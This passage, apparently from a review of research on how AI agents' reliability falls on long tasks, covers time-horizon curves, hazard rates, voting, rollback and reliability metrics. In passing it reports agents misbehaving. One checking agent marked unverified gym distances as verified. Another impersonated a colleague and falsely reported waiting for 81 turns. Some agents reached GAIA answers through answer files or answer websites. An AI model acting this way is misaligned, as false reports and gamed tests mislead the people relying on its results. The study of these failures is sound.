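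The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

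Equal gains on METR's chart can also differ in how hard they are to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian allowed for a curved relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI, and their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did. They found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

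The 50% horizon isn't much help to a business that needs its agent to be right 99% of the time. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and to time people on. METR has only 228 tasks spread over all lengths, too few to rule out success rates below 99% at any one length. A few faulty tasks would also ruin the estimate. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the grader, a perfect agent would score 98% and appear to have no 99% horizon.

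### Constant or falling risk

One way around this is to work out the 99% horizon from the 50% horizon, which requires knowing the shape of the curve between them. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple shape. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human working time. This chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, success halves with every additional horizon:

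success = 2^(−t/h)

This model has the same form as p^n, but it measures the length of a task in minutes instead of steps. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

By eye, Ord's curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer adjustable parameter. Ord's curve predicts that the 80% horizon will be 32% of the 50% horizon. The measured figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 25%, within the margin of error.

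People fit the constant-hazard pattern less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would put their success rate at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but noted that combining results from people of different abilities could produce the same effect.

Jacob Hilton proposed another explanation in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A longer task has more parts, so it is also more likely to contain a very hard one. In Hilton's model, the task draws a number of random difficulties in proportion to its length, the agent draws a number of random skills in proportion to its ability, and the agent succeeds if the highest number overall is one of its own. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so

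success = agent's draws / (agent's draws + task's draws)

This is METR's log-logistic curve with β equal to 1. When Hilton fitted METR's data, the models' values of β ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, reasonably close to 1. Ord replied that the constant hazard was only a first approximation and that he expected something to replace it eventually.

By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used the Weibull curve, a standard extension of the constant-hazard curve:

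success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord. It was around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, an agent ten hours into a task has about 40% of the hazard it had after one hour.

The table compares the curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

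| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task | Success on a 100-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 25% | 0.1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 30 seconds | 35% | 6% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 2.5 hours | 6 minutes | 33% | 9% |

Under constant hazard, the 99% horizon is ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or about 1/69, of the 50% horizon, which gives 8.7 minutes. Under the Weibull curve, the fraction is that same ratio to the power 1/k. With k = 0.6, it is about 1/1,160, which gives 31 seconds.

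For a given 50% horizon, an agent whose hazard falls over time is more likely to complete very long tasks than one with a constant hazard, but the tasks it can complete with high reliability are shorter. This is because more of its risk comes at the start, which every task includes.

The Weibull and log-logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, but Ord reports that the log-logistic curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. The gap depends on the fitted values. It is twelvefold in the table above and would be only about fourfold with β = 0.8. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he found it more plausible in advance, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. His uncertainty seems right, because with k = 0.37, the human value, a person with a 10-hour horizon would succeed less than 99% of the time on any task longer than 0.4 seconds, which is hard to believe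 of skilled professionals.

The choice of curve also affects forecasts. If horizons keep doubling every 131 days and the curves keep their shape, the 99% horizon would reach 10 hours about 2.2 years after the 50% horizon does under constant hazard, but about 3.7 years after it under the Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

A curve can show a falling hazard even if the hazard never falls in any task. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1 per hour. At the start, the average hazard is 0.55 per hour. Three hours in, the agent is still on track in 74% of the easy tasks but only 5% of the hard ones. Nearly all the remaining tasks are easy, so the average hazard among them is down to 0.16 per hour. The average falls because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks, not because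 it has become more reliable.

In this example, the 50% horizon is 1.8 hours. A model that assumed the same constant hazard for all tasks would predict 2% success on ten-hour tasks. The actual success rate is 18%, and almost all of the successes are on easy tasks.

Ord pointed out this possibility in a footnote to the original paper, and METR's data do seem to mix easy and hard tasks of the same length. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, when the model's estimated horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across the models METR tested, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. The figure would have been about 60% if runs were independent and tasks of the same length were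 equally hard.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can therefore have very different success rates on different two-hour tasks. If a company wants it to do one particular two-hour job repeatedly, the agent will probably succeed nearly every time or fail nearly every time. A few trial runs of that job would be more informative than METR's average.

The mixing also undermines the argument for a falling hazard. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard can produce any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less, or any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less. Tasks with rising hazards can produce these curves too. Hamilton's estimates of k, however precise, therefore don't establish that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

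Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. Under a constant hazard, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour is easier than the first, so the single task would have to be longer than two hours to be as hard as two successes on the one-hour task. If the hazard rises, the single task would have to be shorter than two hours.

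Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the most capable models in the newer data, succeeding twice on a task was typically about as hard as succeeding once on a task 1.4 times as long, which points towards a rising hazard. In the older data, the same pattern held for all five of the leading models, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches in case runs launched together had failed for a shared reason, such as a server fault.

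In the newer data, only five of the ten leading models had enough runs for that comparison, and three of those five showed a rising hazard. When Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten clearly showed one. The test also assumes that long tasks contain the same mix of easy and hard work as short ones, which nobody can check from these data. If a task that takes a person twice as long is usually more than twice as hard for an agent, the result would look like a rising hazard even if the risk stayed constant within each task.

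The formula p^n, which gives the chance of completing n independent steps that each succeed with probability p, best describes work such as 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems. METR would treat those as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because it wants tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces. A typical long task in its set is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem, so an eight-hour task of this kind isn't simply a one-hour task repeated eight times. To separate the effects of length and difficulty, researchers need to give agents the same task at several lengths.

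## Experiments that vary the length of the task

An experimenter who makes up a task can lengthen it without making any one step harder, which METR can't do with jobs like debugging. Tasks that can be lengthened this way are usually artificial, such as adding up numbers for a hundred turns.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates three senses of "long": the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can read at once, and whether information survives from one step or session to the next. A task can need many steps and still fit in a small context window if the harness summarises as it goes.

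### Adding up a list

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to the running total and reported the result. The dictionary stayed in the prompt and the experimenters picked the words, so the model only had to repeat the same easy step and needed neither knowledge of its own nor a plan.

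When answering without reasoning first, all but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, which is equivalent to a constant accuracy of about 95% per turn. Accuracy per turn actually fell as the run went on, so applying p^n to accuracy on the first few turns would have predicted longer runs.

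Sinha and colleagues also tested how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. In 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These four leading models of the same year differed by a factor of 18, although all of them could add shorter lists. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, could add no more than six numbers. All of these models now have successors, and an agent with a tool for running code would do the sum in one step.

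### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy in the running sum could have fallen because the text the model reads gets longer with each turn, or because that text contains more and more of the model's own mistakes.

To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the history with made-up ones, chose what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as right if the model correctly added the new number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. An error carried forward in the total therefore didn't make later turns count as wrong.

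Even when the history contained no mistakes, the smaller models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone hurts performance somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, showed almost none of this decline. But even they did worse as the share of mistakes in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This is probably because models learn by predicting how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

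Models trained to reason before they answer did not show self-conditioning. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were about equally accurate on turn 100 whether all their earlier answers were right or all were wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Prompting ordinary models to write out their reasoning did not remove the effect. Since most leading models now reason before answering, self-conditioning in this form is probably a smaller problem than it was in 2025.

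It is harder to say how often self-conditioning affects agents at work. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent tests and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled it. In one, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results, but nobody tested whether a clean history would have helped.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, edited the history of a task with several separate parts. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed 400 ledger entries in each of 20 runs. For each entry, it wrote a running count and added two numbers, unless it had seen the entry's code before, in which case it had to flag a duplicate. Without intervention, it never miscounted. In a follow-up, Serval raised one count in the history by 10, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When the harness stated the correct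 count before every entry, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

That correct count came from a program that already had it. An agent in practice rarely has such a program, but it can often look information up again. The refund agent could reread the order just before paying, so that the payment doesn't depend on what it wrote about the order several steps earlier.

Extra text also caused errors. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each entry, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, although the additions were hardly affected. A useful block listing the codes already seen had the same effect on the count. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, cites a similar result for web agents. The agents' success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task was placed inside a longer history, even though the information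 they needed was still in the context window.

### Longer jobs

Tasks that resemble real work are harder to lengthen. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with three attempts per task in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 runs. In the plain agent loop, average success was 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes, 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52% on longer tasks.

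Each length used different tasks, so the longer ones may also have been harder. The drop in scores depended heavily on the kind of work. On a scale that gives partial credit, software scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document job that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software job of the same length may need 15 to 25. The harness also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens (word fragments), and runs on long tasks are more likely to exceed that limit.

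Some models that were level on short tasks were far apart on long ones.

| Model | Success, up to 5 minutes | Success, over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 55% |

GLM-4.5 Air dropped from first place to fourth, but the top four were within two points of each other on short tasks, so its first place meant little. The gap between Llama and Qwen3 30B was one point on short tasks and 20 on the longest, which is more convincing. However, Llama's lead came from web research and document tasks. On software tasks of more than half an hour, both models succeeded about 12% of the time. A company choosing between them would need to test them on long tasks like its own.

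Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) controlled task length more closely in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. They lengthened existing tasks by inserting steps that no agent could skip, such as extra permission checks, or by joining several tasks into one. They tested GPT-5 mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on web browsing, operating-system commands, databases and simulated robots, in more than 3,100 runs.

As tasks got longer, success rates usually held steady or fell slightly at first, then dropped sharply. Success on web tasks collapsed after very few additions, while success on database and operating-system tasks held up longer. The formula p^n would instead put the steepest fall at the beginning. The real drop may be sharper than the measured one, because the set of tasks at each length also includes all the shorter ones, which raise the average.

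Current models also do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a test of writing code for simulated 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (in Anthropic's Claude Code harness) each scored about a fifth as high on 13-step tasks as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in OpenAI's Codex harness, so the harness can matter a lot on long tasks. But the test sorted existing tasks by length, so its long tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

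### Where the errors enter

Wang, Bai and colleagues also had a model sort the failed runs into seven types. About 72% of failures were of types that arise while the agent works, such as bad plans, misread instructions and errors carried forward from earlier steps. The rest came from lost or forgotten information and false assumptions. They conclude that bigger models alone probably won't solve these problems, but the evidence is weak because it comes from two models from 2025, one of them a "mini".

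The labels are also somewhat uncertain. When two experts labelled the same 40 runs, their agreement was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the model and one person was higher, at 0.84, but the types can't be very precise when experts apply them differently.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced each of 95 failures to the mistake that caused it. Nearly all the failures came from teams of agents answering questions. The mistake typically came early, 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs the transcript contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, but in 60 of those no agent acted on it. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

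In the paper's opening example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

No agent fully corrected its mistake in any of the 95 failures. This makes agents look worse at correcting mistakes than they are, because the study covered only failed runs and recorded the earliest mistake that carried through to the failure. The study also found some mistakes that agents had corrected, but did not count them.

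Wang, Wen and colleagues also asked which controls could have caught each mistake. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have caught the mistake in 74% of the runs, fixing the terms of the task in advance could have caught it in 67%, and checking the agent's beliefs against the environment could have caught it in 43%. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it after being restored.

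Claude made all of these judgments from the transcripts, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The independent judge may also be hard to build, given how poorly Advani's judge models did.

A text search of 58 runs from one of the multi-agent systems found that 26 ended when the model provider's content filter crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labellers had blamed 21 of those 25 failures on an agent other than the one that crashed.

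### A projection that does not follow

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a much steeper decline than the other studies. In its most agent-like task, the agent follows a hidden chain and must look up each link to find the next. Seven of nine models solved every two-link chain (the paper's text gives eight as at or near the ceiling, but its table shows seven). None solved more than a third of the 16-link chains.

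The models are old or small, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Every success rate for this task is a multiple of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs. A model that fails all 15 could still have a true success rate of 20%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 100% on two links, 7% on four, 13% on eight and 33% on sixteen, which does not look like a steady decline.

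Mittal concludes that success follows p^n, where p is the chance of completing one step and n is the number of steps. This formula was the best fit for 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. It doesn't fit Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest model on eight-link chains. The model solved 87% of those chains, so the formula gives 0.87², or 76%, for 16 links, but the model solved 13%.

A bigger problem is that Mittal's projections for other tasks don't match the per-step success rate they are based on. From a mean rate of 0.61 per step, Mittal projects 42% success on 8-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks, but 0.61^8 is about 2% and 0.61^100 is practically zero. No single rate gives both figures, because 42% success over 8 steps requires 90% per step and 24% over 100 steps requires 98.6%.

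These figures may be averages of separate projections for each model and task. If so, combinations with a rate close to 100% would keep the average up at any length. The 24% would then mostly reflect how many easy combinations the study included, and it would be of little use for predicting how an agent will perform in production.

### Falling accuracy and falling hazard

An agent's accuracy can fall as a run goes on, as in these experiments, even if its hazard rate falls as tasks get longer, as in the curves that fit METR's data. These results seem contradictory, but accuracy within a run counts every step of every run, including runs that have already gone wrong, whereas the hazard rate counts only first failures among runs still on track.

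Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. Suppose also that after its first mistake, the agent gets half of its remaining steps right.

| Step | Accuracy, all runs | Chance of a first mistake, runs with none so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 74% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 70% | 1.3% |

Accuracy falls because more and more runs contain a mistake. The hazard falls only because hard tasks tend to fail sooner, which leaves a larger share of easy ones, as in the earlier example of mixed tasks.

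Mittal found that accuracy dropped from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interpreted this as a rising hazard. The drop could equally come from runs that went wrong early and stayed wrong.

The risk of a first error can also rise within a single task, as it seems to for smaller models when the text gets long, but the content of the later steps matters too. In Serval's ledger, the risk of a first error in spotting repeated codes was about six times as high after step 200, but only the later entries repeated codes from 150 or 300 entries back. For codes last seen 5 or 40 entries earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterwards.

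In Khanal and colleagues' study, the decline in average success slows as tasks get longer, much as it does in METR's data. Khanal and colleagues nevertheless describe the decline as faster than a constant risk per step would produce, citing two models as examples. They assume that tasks in the 30-minute to two-hour group are about four times as long as the shortest ones. On that assumption, eight of their ten models did better on those tasks than constant risk predicts. If length is measured by human working time, the gap is much wider. At constant risk, 76% success on five-minute tasks would fall to about 0.1% on two-hour tasks, but the models averaged 52% on tasks at least that long.

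### Splitting and voting

Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent for each. They project that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 80% to 93%, its rate on short tasks. They didn't test this, and they overlook that every piece has to succeed. With four pieces at 93% each, the whole task would succeed about 74% of the time, less than the 80% without splitting. A two-hour task split into five-minute pieces would have 24 pieces and succeed about 17% of the time.

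Splitting a task helps if something checks each piece. With a perfect check, one retry per piece, and independent failures, the chance that all 24 pieces succeed would be 89%.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task into the smallest possible steps in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

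The MAKER system makes a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The harness repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, because faulty reasoning often produces such answers.

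If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power 1,048,575 gives the chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error.

| Accuracy of one vote | No voting (k = 1) | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

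With k = 3, MAKER made every move correctly. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so at these accuracies a puzzle ten times as long would increase it by at most one or two votes.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step and errors don't recur on the same step. GPT-4.1 mini mostly met these conditions. In two trials on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times, although one step in the full puzzle took 18 rounds of voting.

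The steps also have to be small, because two answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly, and answers to longer steps can differ in more ways. By the paper's formula, at 99% accuracy per move, steps of 1,000 moves would cost about 23,000 times as much in total as single moves.

Under the supplied strategy, each step of this puzzle has one correct move, and the next call needs little information beyond the position of the disks on the pegs. Few office tasks divide so neatly, and a reply to a customer can be worded in different ways and still be acceptable. A short program can also solve the puzzle. The experiment shows that a system can carry out a known plan reliably even when its individual steps are unreliable, but MAKER didn't have to find the plan.

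Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, where a majority vote on every turn of the running sum barely improved the results of Google's Gemma3 12B. The votes probably shared many errors because they all came from a model given the same history, including old mistakes. MAKER's calls don't include earlier mistakes unless one has changed the position.

### Trimming the history and keeping notes

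Trimming the history also hides old mistakes from the model, and it takes less compute. Sinha and colleagues found that models lasted longer when they saw only the most recent turns, but Mittal found that success fell faster when the harness shortened the history. The difference may come from the tasks. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum, where the last total contains everything the model needs from the history. In one of Mittal's tasks, the model must track several account balances, and a shortened history can lose one.

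Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total before each addition, but the results were disappointing. Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of space in their context windows. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 hardly improved, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad whose contents the harness repeated on every turn. On tasks longer than half an hour, the notepad helped none of the ten models and, by the paper's count, hurt six. Two of those six lost only 0.03 on the partial-credit scale, the same as a model counted as unaffected, so only four clearly did worse. Kimi K2.5 lost the most, at 0.14. Writing notes takes steps, and repeating them on every turn fills the context window.

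### Going back to a saved state

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier point in its run. The harness saves the agent's history and files at every step. When the agent decides it is stuck, it picks a saved point and writes a note about what went wrong. The harness then restores the history and files from that point and adds the note.

Letting agents go back to an earlier state raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62% to 88% on 82 engineering tasks. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing command-line test, where the rate rose from 79% to 83%. The fairest comparison started agents from identical copies of the states reached in 50 failed runs. Agents that could go back completed 30% of the tasks, compared with 8% for agents that could only continue.

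In one task, an agent repaired a software library and then ran a tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote six files it was supposed to preserve. An agent that carried on from there tried to recreate the files but never matched the originals. An agent that started over recovered the files but lost its repairs, and failed in 26 attempts. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before it ran the tool, kept the repairs, and finished the task.

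All the parts of the rollback were necessary. Success was 44% when the harness restored the history but not the files, and 51% without the note, both worse than with no rollback. The note probably matters because the agent would otherwise return to the same bad plan once its state was restored. Wang, Wen and colleagues expected this to happen in most of their failures. Unlike the notepad, the note is written only when the agent goes back.

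The gains were largest on tasks where the ordinary agent's runs were long. Some of those runs were probably long because the agent got stuck, which also left more room for improvement.

The agents in the main test also had unusually good feedback. After each submission, a program reported the first requirement they had not met, which showed them when to go back. The refund agent has no such program. AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working folder, so it could not undo a sent email or a payment.

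## Repeating and disturbing the same task

Two different agents can have the same average success rate. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of its tasks and never solves the others, while a second agent solves every task half the time. Both average 50%. The first agent's pass^8 (the average chance that all eight runs of a task succeed) is also 50%, but the second agent's is 0.5^8, or 0.4%. A shop could give the first agent the requests it always handles and send the rest to its staff, but any request given to the second agent might fail.

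Agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^8 scores, and how much the scores can differ depends on that average. For a given average, pass^8 is lowest when every task has the same success rate, and highest when the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the rest.

| Average success | Lowest pass^8 | Highest pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 80% | 17% | 80% |
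| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |

τ-bench brought pass^k into agent testing in 2024, but most agent tests still report one accuracy figure from one run, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. A recent exception is Weekday's *Recruiting coordination*, a company's test in which agents schedule interviews using résumés, a shared calendar and four people who each know part of the answer. Claude Sonnet 5 passed every run in 60% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5 in 40%, while two versions of GPT-5.6 never did. Each Claude model had only 15 runs, apparently three runs of five scenarios, so Sonnet's lead comes down to one scenario.

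### Twelve measures of reliability

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. That definition is hard to apply to agents because nobody has settled what counts as a failure or which tasks and conditions to include. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues instead borrow four concerns from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They split these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

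Consistency is about what happens when an agent repeats a task under the same conditions. If p is the share of runs that succeed on one task, then

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)^2

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails. Of the two agents that average 50%, the first would score 1 and the second 0.

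A small number of runs makes the score too high. Five runs can't split evenly, so an agent with a true success rate of 50% would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, or 0.33 with three runs. The preprint's formula made scores too low, giving 0 to every task with mixed results, even four successes out of five. Four readers independently noticed this, and the team corrected it in the final version.

The other consistency measures compare runs by the kinds of action an agent takes, the order of those actions, and the resources it uses. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on the next is hard to budget for, even if both runs succeed.

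Robustness is about disturbances. The researchers reword the instructions, make tools fail, or change the format of the data, and then calculate

robustness = accuracy with the disturbance / accuracy without it

with a maximum of 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when users phrase their requests differently scores 0.75 for prompt robustness.

Predictability is how well an agent can estimate the chance that it has succeeded. Calibration compares its stated confidence with its success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks it rates at 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

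An agent can do well on one of these and badly on the other. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks and gives every task a confidence of 70%, its calibration is perfect, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which results to check. The overall predictability score therefore uses the Brier score, which reflects both. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The agent that always answers 70% scores 0.79. An agent with the same accuracy that gives 95% confidence to the tasks it completes and 30% to the tasks it fails scores 0.97.

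Safety here means limited damage, and it has two parts. Compliance is the share of tasks on which the agent breaks none of a set of rules, whether or not breaking them does any harm. For example, an airline agent violates a rule if it skips the identity check because a caller has offered a booking reference, even if the caller really is the passenger. Harm severity covers only tasks with a violation and weights the worst one at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is

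safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall reliability score but leave safety out, because an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent wipes a customer's records in one run out of 100 and breaks no rules in the others. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety would probably raise its overall score. The researchers recommend a separate, hard constraint that safety must not decline.

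### Fifteen models on two tests

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked through two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, each with one short correct answer. The second has 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, left after 24 with errors were removed.

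According to the paper, every agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where that setting was available. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. For the environment test, the researchers changed details such as date formats and data field names. They also injected faults into tool calls with probability 0.2. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100.

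Before the final version, the team also blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers. Agents had been able to access a file containing the correct answer, and some had gone straight to websites that host the answers. The team fixed a fault in the harness that had made every task with an Excel file fail.

### Small gains, partly because of the score

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's fixed tools and rules make consistent behavior easier, though the difference could also come from how hard the tasks are or how the tests work.

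Princeton's dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists the exact scores. On τ-bench, the oldest model, Claude 3 Haiku, has an overall reliability of 0.70 (*Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*), and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has 0.89 (*GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*). Accuracy rose much more, from 20.5% to 79.5%. On GAIA, the same two models have reliability scores of 0.69 and 0.79.

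The gains are small partly because a poor agent can score well. In *Benchmark*, the GAIA page of Princeton's dashboard, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) have the same outcome consistency, 0.84, because the first mostly fails consistently while the second mostly succeeds consistently. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measures to be independent of accuracy, but a customer would be unlikely to call the first agent reliable.

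Each agent's accuracy and outcome consistency give a rough count of the τ-bench tasks it solved every time. The published accuracies fit three runs per task, not five, because 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that percentage. With three runs per task, the two measures leave only a few possibilities. The middle row uses Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

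| Model | Solved in all three runs | Mixed results | Failed in all three runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 1 to 3 tasks | 7 tasks | 16 to 18 tasks | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 12 or 13 tasks | 6 tasks | 7 or 8 tasks | 0.795 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 18 or 19 tasks | 5 tasks | 2 or 3 tasks | 0.829 |

GPT-5.5's pass^3 is therefore 69% or 73%, up from 46% or 50% for GPT-5.2 four months earlier. Outcome consistency barely changed because most of the improvement came from tasks that GPT-5.2 always failed and GPT-5.5 always solved. Pass^3 is more useful than outcome consistency for a company that needs every run to succeed. With 26 tasks, though, a single task changes pass^3 by almost four percentage points.

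GPT-5.5 was much less consistent on GAIA, where it averaged 62.8% with an outcome consistency of 0.60. Calculated from those two figures, its chance of solving a task twice in a row is about 50%.

GPT-5.5's route to the answer also varied more on GAIA. It scored 0.71 for choosing the same kinds of action from run to run but only 0.53 for taking them in the same order, a pattern Rabanser and colleagues found across the models. Its score of 0.61 for resource use means that the amount it used typically varied between runs by about half of the average. On harder questions, costs became less predictable for most models, and Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions.

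Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ. The scoring may also contribute, since a small model that fails most tasks every time is scored as consistent on them.

### Broken tools and reworded requests

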